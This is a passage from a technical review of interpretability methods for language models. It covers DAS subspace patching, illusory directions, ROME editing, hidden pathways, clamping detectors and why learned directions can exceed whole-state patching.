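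They use unit 3 of the toy network as their example because Makelov and colleagues regard it as sound. The readout is (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line through that vector. The part of (0, 0, 1) that lies on this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the difference (4, 0, 4) has a dot product of 0.8 with this part, and the edit is 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16). This edit raises the output by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8, which is only 20% of the increase of 4 from copying unit 3.

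The same calculation for the suspect direction gives a row-space part of (0, 0.57, 0.28) and an output of 2.6, so this direction keeps 40%. In this form, the test penalizes the sound direction more than the suspect one.

However, this isn't the test that Makelov and colleagues ran. They patched the subspace that p_r spans, which means rescaling p_r to length 1 first. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote and say that it would make the sound direction look even worse. The arithmetic shows the opposite. The edit uses p_r twice, once to read the difference and once to write it, so rescaling divides the effect by the squared length of p_r:

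share of the effect kept = (p_r·δ) / (p·δ) without rescaling

share of the effect kept = (p_r·δ) / (‖p_r‖² × p·δ) with rescaling

The squared length is 0.2 for unit 3 and 0.4 for the suspect direction. Dividing 20% by 0.2 and 40% by 0.4 gives 100% in both cases.

| Direction in the toy network | Effect of the full patch | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
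| Unit 3: (0, 0, 1) | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Suspect direction: (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 100% | 40% | 100% |

So the sound direction passes the rescaled test, but the suspect one does too. The test can't distinguish any two directions that affect this network's output, because the row space is a single line and they all have the same rescaled row-space part, up to sign.

The result changes if we treat units 1 and 2 of the toy network as the MLP and unit 3 as the residual stream that passes around it. The MLP's readout is now (0, 2), so its row space is unit 2 alone. The row-space part of the suspect direction lies along the dormant unit, so patching it has no effect with or without rescaling. Unit 3 has its own readout and keeps 100% of its effect. The test now separates the two directions, but only because we had already grouped units 1 and 2 without unit 3.

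The general argument about null spaces is also weaker against the rescaled test than the reply suggests. If p points along δ, patching along p copies the whole difference between the two states, and the rescaled row-space part produces exactly the same MLP output, however much of p lies in the null space. Overlap with the null space alone therefore doesn't make a direction fail the test. A sound direction at some other angle to δ could still lose part of its effect, so a moderate drop would be only weak evidence that a direction is unsound. In GPT-2 the drop was much larger for the MLP direction, which kept 29% of its effect, than for the residual direction, which kept 91%.

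Lange and colleagues also patched the null-space and row-space parts as two independent directions, and the effect of the MLP direction again disappeared. W sends the null-space part to zero, so this patch changes the MLP's output exactly as the rescaled row-space patch does and is not a separate check. Makelov and colleagues extended the two-direction patch to the 100-dimensional MLP subspace, where separating the parts reduced the logit-difference score from 62% to 17% and IIA from 13% to 2%.

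### Swapping one fact for another

A second experiment produced much stronger effects. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls correctly. For each pair and each layer tested, they trained a direction in the MLP at the last token of the subject's name. For a pair such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the aim was that patching from the Colosseum would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

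The learned directions changed the answer for a large share of the pairs. Patching the whole MLP, or only the row-space part of the learned direction, had almost no effect on the preference between the two answers. The difference between the two hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the direction and about 0.4 with the row-space part.

Wu and colleagues reject this design because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. The design implements a trivial causal model, "return the source's answer". Many directions could do that for one pair, and there is no reason to expect any to work for other landmarks. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on different ones.

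This criticism is right about DAS, because a success rate on training pairs is weak evidence of whether DAS would find a misleading direction when used properly. But the direction's disconnected and dormant parts explain why patching it works when patching the whole MLP doesn't, which overfitting doesn't explain. The facts experiment shows how a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but not how often a careful researcher would encounter one.

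The name experiment tested generalisation but had a very low IIA, while the facts experiment changed many answers but didn't test generalisation.

### From patches to edited weights

The facts experiment also bears on a puzzle about editing models. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, changes a stored fact by adding a rank-one matrix abᵀ to the matrix W of one MLP. If the MLP's state for a particular prompt is h_b, every patch along a direction p has an equivalent edit of this kind. Choose a = (p·δ)Wp and any b for which b·h_b = 1. Then

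(W + abᵀ)h_b = Wh_b + (p·δ)Wp = W(h_b + (p·δ)p)

The edited weights give the same MLP output at that token as the patch. Unlike the patch, they also affect all the other tokens, but Makelov and colleagues found this made a negligible difference to the predictions.

They also did the reverse, approximating ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction whose vector could have any length. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edits and their approximations were very similar. When they removed the null-space part of the vector, the intervention almost entirely stopped working. They didn't rescale the remaining part, so this comparison is open to the same doubt as the unrescaled row-space test.

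The puzzle comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. To locate each fact, Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the original values at chosen layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then used ROME to replace the fact at different layers and compared the results.

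Hase and colleagues found that edits worked no better at layers with strong tracing effects, although they should if it is best to edit a fact where it is stored. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. On average, ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer they tested except the last.

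Such uniformly high scores leave little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues nevertheless found similar results with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. Tracing predicted success somewhat when the edit had to restore the correct answer from a noisy prompt, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for this. An MLP that doesn't store a fact can still receive information about the subject and write to directions that determine the answer, and a rank-one edit can connect the two. The explanation is plausible, but they demonstrated it in GPT-2 XL, not in the model where Hase and colleagues measured the mismatch. They don't regard the edit itself as an illusion, since the purpose of editing is to change the model. But it would be a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the fact was stored in that layer.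 The dispute here is over the same kind of inference, from a successful DAS patch to the location of a concept.

### Why such directions may be common

Makelov and colleagues expect many MLPs to contain misleading directions. They assume only a common arrangement in which an early component writes a concept along a direction r in the residual stream, a later component reads it there, and an MLP between them plays no part in the task.

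1. The MLP can write along r. Its output matrix W has full rank, so some direction v in its neurons satisfies Wv = r.
2. This direction is dormant, because the MLP doesn't normally contribute to the task.
3. The MLP's neurons nevertheless vary with the concept, because the MLP reads the residual stream, which contains it.
4. Three quarters of the neuron space is null space, and some of the variation falls there. This provides a disconnected direction u.
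5. Patching along a mixture of u and v therefore writes the concept along r.

Step 3 could fail, since each neuron applies a non-linear function that might destroy the information. To test this, Makelov and colleagues either added a small vector to GPT-2's residual stream or subtracted it, and trained a classifier to tell which from the MLP's neurons. The classifier was right 83% of the time on average when the vector was 0.1% as long as the residual state, and 99.6% of the time when it was 10% as long, so the information usually seems to survive.

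Step 2 is less secure. Wang and colleagues found that the layer 8 MLP as a whole contributes little, but it could contain two subspaces that both carry the name order and cancel each other, like the first two terms of x − x + x. Patching the whole MLP would miss them, while patching only one would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely because strong contributions would have to cancel almost exactly, and because the same argument would apply to every MLP between the two components, even one with random weights. The random-weight result is the better reason, because a random MLP can contain subspaces that cancel algebraically but hasn't learned to use them.

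Wu and colleagues agree that these directions will be common. They call the phenomenon "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" and would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Later studies have tested how often DAS selects such directions.

### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find information about the name order in the residual stream after layer 8, and both conclude that the layer 8 MLP carries little or none of it when the model runs normally. Lange and colleagues had already conceded that calling the effect an illusion may be a "judgment call".

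The authorship overlaps too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda wrote the 2023 paper and thanked Atticus Geiger, the lead author of the original DAS paper, for help with parts of the text. Geiger then co-wrote the reply, and he is listed third of four authors on the conference version of the 2023 paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

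Much of the remaining disagreement is about the difference between control and use. The MLP direction gives partial control of the output, but according to both sides' accounts of the MLP, the model doesn't use that direction to represent the name order. Wu and colleagues are right that the patch reveals something true about the network, but the patch is misleading about what the network does with ordinary inputs.

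It is also unclear which test should identify a misleading direction. The row-space test depends on where one component ends and another begins. Comparison with whole-state patching has a different problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the residual direction Makelov and colleagues consider sound also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. *Parasite Features* (2026) proposes a broader definition that treats a direction as suspect if it joins any two causally unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. Under this definition, the steering direction needn't be dormant and the separating direction needn't be disconnected.

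Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking the result by other means. All of the model's computation at a token passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there the way the name order bypasses the layer 8 MLP. This removes the cause of their GPT-2 example, but it doesn't guarantee that a successful patch avoids dormant pathways. In the three-unit network, the whole signal also passes through the patched hidden state, yet patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 still works.

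## How often trained interventions rely on pathways the model does not use

A dormant pathway becomes active only when an edit moves the hidden state somewhere ordinary inputs never do. Grant and colleagues tested whether common interventions move hidden states away from natural ones, which are those the model produces without edits. In later work, researchers planted dormant pathways in language models and counted how often interventions succeeded by using them.

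### Why a swap can produce an unnatural state

Suppose a model's hidden states have two coordinates and all lie on a circle of radius 1. If the base state is (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 0), copying the source's first coordinate into the base state gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so no input produces it.

Grant and colleagues proved that swapping coordinates between natural states always gives another natural state only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. If the natural states form a convex set (one without holes or dents), that set must be a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. A filled unit disc doesn't meet this condition, because giving (1, 0) the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

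The choice of subspace matters in DAS because the alignment map sets the axes along which an edit copies values. For example, days of the week are represented on a circle. Copying both of the circle's dimensions produces the representation of another day, but copying only one can produce a point off the circle.

Grant and colleagues checked real models by comparing edited states with the natural states they were meant to imitate. They tested difference-of-means patching and sparse autoencoder reconstructions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Boundless DAS in the Llama-based model that Wu and colleagues had studied. The samples ranged from 100 contexts at four token positions for difference-of-means patching to 2,000 reconstructed states for the autoencoder. They mainly measured the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the edited states would have to move to match the natural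 ones. All three methods produced states that diverged from the natural distribution. This divergence alone doesn't show a problem, because it may not affect later layers.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A divergence is harmless if the later computation gives the same result with or without it. The simplest case is a change in the null space of the next weight matrix. Another case is when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. A swap may give that coordinate a value that never occurs with the other coordinates' values, but if the sign is right, the output is the same as for a natural state.

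A divergence is pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, which Grant and colleagues define as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. Their example is a small network with three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural hidden states. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a B state should turn it into an A state.

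| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A₂: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B₁: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₂: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₁ after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B₂ after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit succeeds on both B states. On B₁ it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. On B₂ it produces exactly the same unit values as the natural state A₁, so the divergence is harmless. Both edited states are 0.87 away from the nearest natural state, so this distance doesn't distinguish the two cases.

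Grant and colleagues show that projecting the edited B₁ onto the line between A₁ and A₂ switches unit 3 off again, and the network no longer outputs A. But the edited B₂ projects to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so this repair would also undo the harmless edit.

A divergence can also look harmless in one context and change behaviour in another. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can push the output towards a third class. At a signal strength of 0.9, every natural state keeps its class, but the edited B₁ switches to the third class because unit 3 adds to the signal. A researcher would have to test every context to rule out such effects.

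Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on what the researcher claims. In their slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a" pathway that does X from finding "the" pathway that does X. An edit that works through unit 3 supports the first claim because it shows that the unit can control the behavior, but it is misleading about the second because the model does not normally use unit 3 to do X.

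### Training edits to stay near natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. For each training pair, they collect natural hidden states from inputs whose variables already have the values that the edit should produce, and average them into a target h_CL. The *Counterfactual Latent* (CL) loss is smallest when the edited state ĥ matches this target in position and direction:

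L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

They first applied it to Boundless DAS on a task about prices. With a small weight on the new term, the edited states moved closer to the natural ones and IIA stayed about the same. The method requires natural inputs with exactly the right combination of values. The existing dataset contained few of these, so they had to generate more.

They then tested a version that applies the loss only within the subspaces found by DAS. The test network was a small classifier with ten classes defined by two correlated features, and another 16 dimensions were noise. The earth mover's distance along the two features was 0.032 after training on outputs alone and 0.007 after training on the CL loss alone. IIA was above 99% in both cases, so it barely reflected the difference.

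The difference mattered more when they trained the subspace on one cluster of classes and tested it on another. In that test, the CL loss gave higher IIA. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.1 in distance went with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA on the new cluster, and distance explained 73% of the variance. The runs used three different loss functions, so effects of the loss other than divergence could also explain this correlation.

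*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a partly similar result in a real model, Pythia-1B. DAS directions failed on sentences unlike the training set, while whole-state patching gave similar scores on both sets. The paper attributes the failure to overfitting and doesn't test whether the directions used hidden pathways.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't remove hidden pathways either. Even a small divergence can activate one, and the CL loss penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike. They had no general method for telling the two apart.

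### Planting pathways with a known effect

Such a method is hard to evaluate because nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary model work through pathways the model uses. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, add hidden pathways to pretrained models, then switch those pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. The agreement task has openings such as "The keys near the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and the gender task has openings such as "The king from Paris said that", which should continue with "he". Interventions edit the residual stream at the subject or at the last token. A planted unit sits in a later layer, reads the last token's state x along a direction u, and computes

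a = max(0, u·x − b)

The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. For example, if that value is 4.0 and b is 4.2, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But if an edit raises u·x to 5.2, the unit outputs 1 and changes the scores of the candidate words.

Each modified model has 24 such units. Half read directions along which natural states vary a lot, so an edit can activate them by overshooting. The rest read directions along which natural states hardly vary. Half of the units favour a particular answer in a way that can help an edit succeed, and the others push in random directions. The pathways come in four families:

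| Family | Where the planted signal goes | What is unnatural when it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | new units that write to the output | units that are normally 0 become active |
| Hijack | one existing neuron | the neuron leaves its normal range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | some neurons leave their normal range |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each held within its normal range | only the combination of values |

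The in-range family is the hardest to detect. In a simple example from Grant and colleagues, a network computes y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and its decision depends on the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so these two terms cancel. If the base is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes y from 1 to −1, the source's value. Every coordinate still has a value that occurs naturally, but h₁ and h₂ no longer cancel. Grant and colleagues consider such cancelling pairs unlikely in practical models.

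Liu and Chen label each intervention by comparing its results with the pathways on and off. For example, an edit might give the desired answer with a logit difference of 4. If switching the pathways off lowers the difference to 1, the pathways accounted for more than half of it, and the intervention counts as *pathway-dominated*. If the difference falls to −1, the answer changes, and the intervention is also a *wrong-mechanism success*.

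### How often DAS used the planted pathways

The study covers 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models, and the table shows how often its successes were pathway-dominated. In the visible families (silent, hijack and distributed), the pathway shows up in the activity of single units.

| Model | Gender: visible families | Gender: in-range | Agreement: visible families | Agreement: in-range |
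|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the gender task, DAS relied on visible planted pathways for 81 to 100% of its successes. In GPT-2 it also succeeded on 87 to 91% of the test pairs, so a high success rate on new pairs did not show that it had found the model's own mechanism. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, DAS in GPT-2 mostly used that signal instead.

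These percentages show that DAS can select a hidden pathway, but not how often it does so in ordinary models. They depend on how many pathways the researchers added and how strong they made them. In the visible families, an overshoot of one natural standard deviation changes the logit difference by about 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss substantially by using such a shortcut. Ordinarily trained models may have weaker pathways, fewer of them, or none that an edit at the chosen site can reach.

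On GPT-2, DAS could also find the model's own mechanism with little loss of accuracy, but training on outputs alone did not favor that mechanism over the pathways. Liu and Chen added a penalty to the DAS loss for pushing later MLP layers away from their natural activity. On the gender task with visible pathways, the pathway-dominated share fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This penalty applies to how later layers respond to the edited state, whereas the CL loss applies to the edited state itself. They haven't tested the penalty on the larger models.

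Another test used *restricted DAS*, which has to find a direction at right angles to both the k directions along which the hidden states vary most (their top k principal components) and the direction that ordinary DAS finds in the unmodified model. This tests whether DAS still succeeds when it can't use the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. With k = 32, restricted DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26% of gender examples in models with visible pathways, and 76 to 100% of these successes were pathway-dominated.

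But an intervention can succeed after such an exclusion without using a hidden pathway. On agreement in the Pythia models, planted visible pathways dominated in only 20 to 51% of restricted DAS's successes. In the rest, DAS presumably used genuine information about grammatical number outside the excluded directions.

### Detecting a wrong mechanism

A natural way to look for wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the edited state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen compared this with a test of what happens in later layers. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes at the last token on natural prompts with a given answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to the range for the answer that the intervention produced. The score, *hidden-pathway contribution* (HPC), is the resulting loss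 of margin divided by the model's typical margin:

HPC = max(0, margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / median natural margin

If natural prompts have a median margin of 4 and clamping reduces an intervention's margin from 3 to −1, the drop is 4 and the HPC is 4/4 = 1. A harmless divergence that never reaches later layers has an HPC of 0.

The researchers score each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Random guessing would give 0.5. The ranges below cover all four models. The last column shows results for a variant that first moves later activity towards the 30 most similar natural examples.

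| Task and pathways | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, visible | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Gender, in-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Agreement, visible | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Agreement, in-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance did worse than chance at identifying wrong-mechanism successes for every model and every family. These successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones were. A second measure, distance from the plane through nearby natural states, gave almost the same results. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Reversing the score wouldn't give a reliable detector, because on the agreement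 task in Pythia-6.9B, wrong-mechanism successes tended to be slightly farther away.

Other measures at the site were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to movement along directions where natural states vary little, scored 0.60 to 0.73 on gender in GPT-2 but only 0.32 to 0.50 in Qwen. Grant and colleagues proposed a test that isolates the unnatural part of an edit, adds it to other natural states and checks whether the output changes. Its scores in this benchmark ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

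These results are a reason for caution about methods that try to keep edits natural only at the site of the edit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), for example, trains a diffusion model on hidden states and uses it to move steered states back towards the natural distribution. This may well prevent the garbled text that steering can cause, but a hidden state that looks natural can still activate an unusual computation later.

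The high clamping scores for visible pathways partly follow from how the label is defined. A silent unit's natural range is just 0, so clamping switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen call these families a sanity check and treat the in-range family as the informative test. In the in-range family, ordinary clamping worked well only for agreement in GPT-2. Projection helped in both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but for gender in Qwen no detector was reliably better than chance.

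The exact scores are also somewhat unstable. Running one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor lowered the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the clamping test's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Results in unmodified models

Clamping doesn't require planted pathways, so Liu and Chen also applied it to the original models. They counted the successful interventions with an HPC above 1, meaning that unnatural activity in later neurons supplied more than a typical natural margin. For whole-state patching, difference-of-means patching and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successful interventions in every model and task.

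Restricted DAS also found no such cases in GPT-2 or Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, interventions still succeeded 24 to 33% of the time with one principal component and the ordinary DAS direction excluded, but none of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a model can carry the same information along several directions, in which case success outside the expected subspace indicates redundancy rather than a dormant pathway.

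Qwen2.5-7B was the exception:

| Components excluded | Agreement: successes with HPC above 1 | Gender: successes with HPC above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 of 154 (32%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| 4 | 47 of 155 (30%) | 8 of 69 (12%) |
| 32 | 2 of 55 (4%) | 3 of 3 |

All the cases with one or four components excluded came from the last token at layer 20. Whole-state patching produced none at this site, and ordinary DAS produced 2 among 808 successes. The edited states were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural states as those produced by whole-state patching. A stricter test, which clamps only neurons that are almost never active on natural inputs, found no cases. So these interventions drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range rather than activating dormant ones.

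Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the right answer in an unmodified model. Instead of using a hidden pathway, the edits may have pushed the model's own mechanism harder than any natural input does. HPC measures lost margin, so it can be high even when the answer stays the same. If the median natural margin is 4, an edit whose margin falls from 12 to 5 after clamping has an HPC of (12 − 5) / 4 = 1.75. The Qwen candidates had larger margins than whole-state patches at the same site, which is consistent with this explanation. The share on agreement also fell when DAS had to avoid 32 components, although a hidden pathway should matter more when more of the genuine signal is excluded. The pathway may be within those 32 components, or there may be no hidden pathway.

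In the models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 identified 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the visible families, but at most 2.6% in the in-range family. The 0.8% figure for standard interventions is therefore good evidence that they rarely depend on single neurons leaving their normal range. It provides almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of normal values, such as h₁ and h₂ failing to cancel.

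Clamping is also an intervention, so later layers may respond to it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another can compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that the choice of ablation affects which components appear to matter. Liu and Chen acknowledge that compensation could make their test overestimate how much a decision depends on unnatural activity, which matters most for the candidates in Qwen.

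The test covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second layer in the two largest models. It can therefore miss pathways through attention. In unmodified models, *Whose Effect Is It?* found sites where intervening on a learned direction changes the output but patching the whole state does not. Pathways through attention account for most of the effects it found at those sites.

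## When a learned direction does more than the whole hidden state

DAS directions often change the output more than whole-state patching does, even though an interchange intervention along one direction copies only part of the source state. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median DAS score is two to three times that of whole-state patching. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) reports a score of 109.8% for a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B, on a scale where copying the whole state gives 100%.

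In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz define the *excess* as the amount by which a learned intervention's effect is larger than that of whole-state patching at the same site. They argue that most of the excess comes from the training objective, rather than from the direction isolating the concept and leaving out other information that works against it.

### The effect of the whole state

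One of their examples uses a movie review. The base input is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which should continue with "great". The source input has "vile" in place of "sweet" and "hated" in place of "cherished", and should continue with "terrible". The output measure is the log odds of "terrible" over "great". The *total effect*, T, is how much these log odds change when the source input replaces the base input.

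Copying the whole hidden state at the last token after the last layer has an effect of exactly T. Only normalisation and the multiplication that produces the word scores come afterwards, so the model gives the source run's output. Copying the hidden states at every token position of one layer also has an effect of exactly T if the two inputs have the same length.

Patching the whole state at a single position in an earlier layer has its own effect, G, which researchers have to measure. In the movie review, patching either changed word at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moves the log odds about half as far as patching the whole layer, because later layers still get the other word from the base run. G can also be larger than T, which means that a mixture of two runs can give a more extreme result than either run alone. In Pythia-410M, patching the adjective and the verb together gave about 120% of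 T at two middle layers.

Tanyel and Ayvaz use G as the reference for every learned direction because whole-state patching has no parameters to train. It transfers whatever the network computed at the site.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the hidden state. A small edit v then changes the log odds by about w·v, a first-order approximation that treats the later layers as linear. Under this approximation, with δ = h_s − h_b as before, patching the whole state changes the log odds by w·δ. An interchange along a unit vector p adds (p·δ)p to the hidden state and changes the log odds by (w·p)(p·δ).

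Now take a full set of d perpendicular directions, p₁ to p_d. Their effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

(w·p₁)(p₁·δ) + … + (w·p_d)(p_d·δ) = w·δ

One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole hidden state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number, meaning that together they push the output the opposite way.

DAS uses the same direction for every pair of inputs, so the result has to cover averages too. Let M be the average of ½(wδᵀ + δwᵀ) over all pairs. Then, to first order:

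mean effect of direction p = pᵀMp

mean effect of the whole state = tr M

The trace, tr M, is the sum of the diagonal entries of M and also of its eigenvalues. Over all directions p, pᵀMp takes every value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, which are −2.38T and 3.40T in the movie review task. The network and the inputs fix this range before the direction is trained, and the training objective determines where in the range the learned direction falls.

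For example, suppose the hidden state is two-dimensional, changing the concept moves it by δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1). The effect of an edit is then the sum of the edit's two coordinates, and M has eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207.

| What the intervention copies | Edit to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Concept direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
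| Its perpendicular (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The direction with the largest effect is 22.5 degrees away from the concept's direction. It has a larger effect because it moves the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input never changes. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it undoes that movement. This example contains no competing information for the direction with the largest effect to leave out, so its larger effect can't mean that it isolates the concept more cleanly.

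If the gradient is instead w = (0, 1), whole-state patching has no effect, but copying along (0.71, 0.71) has an effect of 0.5. The first coordinate is now disconnected and the second is dormant. Makelov and colleagues called this combination an illusion. The excess in the first example comes from the same geometry at a smaller angle.

### How large the excess can be

The possible excess depends on the angle θ between δ and w. A direction that lies between them, at an angle φ from δ, has the effect ‖w‖‖δ‖ cos φ cos(θ − φ). At φ = 0 and at φ = θ this equals the effect of the whole state, ‖w‖‖δ‖ cos θ. Every direction in between has a larger effect, and the maximum is halfway, at φ = θ/2. There the ratio to the whole is

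largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The formula gives 1.2 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 6.2 at 85 degrees. It also holds for averages if all pairs share one gradient direction. The pairs very nearly share one at the last hidden state, as long as they all contrast the same two answers.

For tasks of this kind, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees between the gradient and the mean change of the state. At that angle, the ratio is about 3.3 and the best direction lies about 40 degrees from the mean change. So most of the change in the last hidden state when the concept changes has no first-order effect on the choice between the two answers.

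A DAS edit can never be longer than δ, but it can still have a much larger effect than real inputs do, because it can point closer to the gradient. When δ is 79.7 degrees from the gradient, the best edit is only 77% as long as δ, yet it moves the state along the gradient by 59% of δ's length, compared with 18% for δ itself.

### Results at the last hidden state

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and on 90 tasks, including all of CausalGym's. For each model and task, they trained one-dimensional DAS at the last hidden state with several objectives, using the same three random starts for each objective.

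The usual objective, cross-entropy, falls from 0.105 to 0.010 as the probability of the source answer rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and reaches zero only when that probability is 1. Training therefore still favours a stronger edit after the output matches the source run's. A squared error, (effect − T)², is smallest when the effect equals T and penalises overshooting as much as falling short.

With cross-entropy, the effect of DAS significantly exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect per model ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T. With squared error, the median distance from T was 3.0%. Training used the same network, data and starting directions for both objectives, so the difference is strong evidence that the objective determines the size of the effect.

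The angle, computed from the training pairs before running DAS, predicted the largest effect of any one direction with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. The direction learned by cross-entropy DAS was close to the predicted one, with a median cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.98.

Of the 65 combinations where DAS didn't significantly exceed T, 27 came from a version of the name task with twenty different names, where even the best single direction stayed below T. Another 27 came from sentences where the base answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability of about 0.5%. Much of the largest possible effect on these sentences comes from making "ever" even less likely, which barely lowers the cross-entropy loss because the probability was already tiny.

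In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the two sentences of a pair can have different nouns, such as "senators" and "minister". If the change of noun counteracted the change of number, whole-state patching would be weaker, and a direction for number alone could legitimately exceed it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation with new pairs that differed only in number. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task, with medians of 1.20T to 2.14T. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. Some other feature of plural nouns could still interfere, since these pairs can't separate number from the other features of a plural form.

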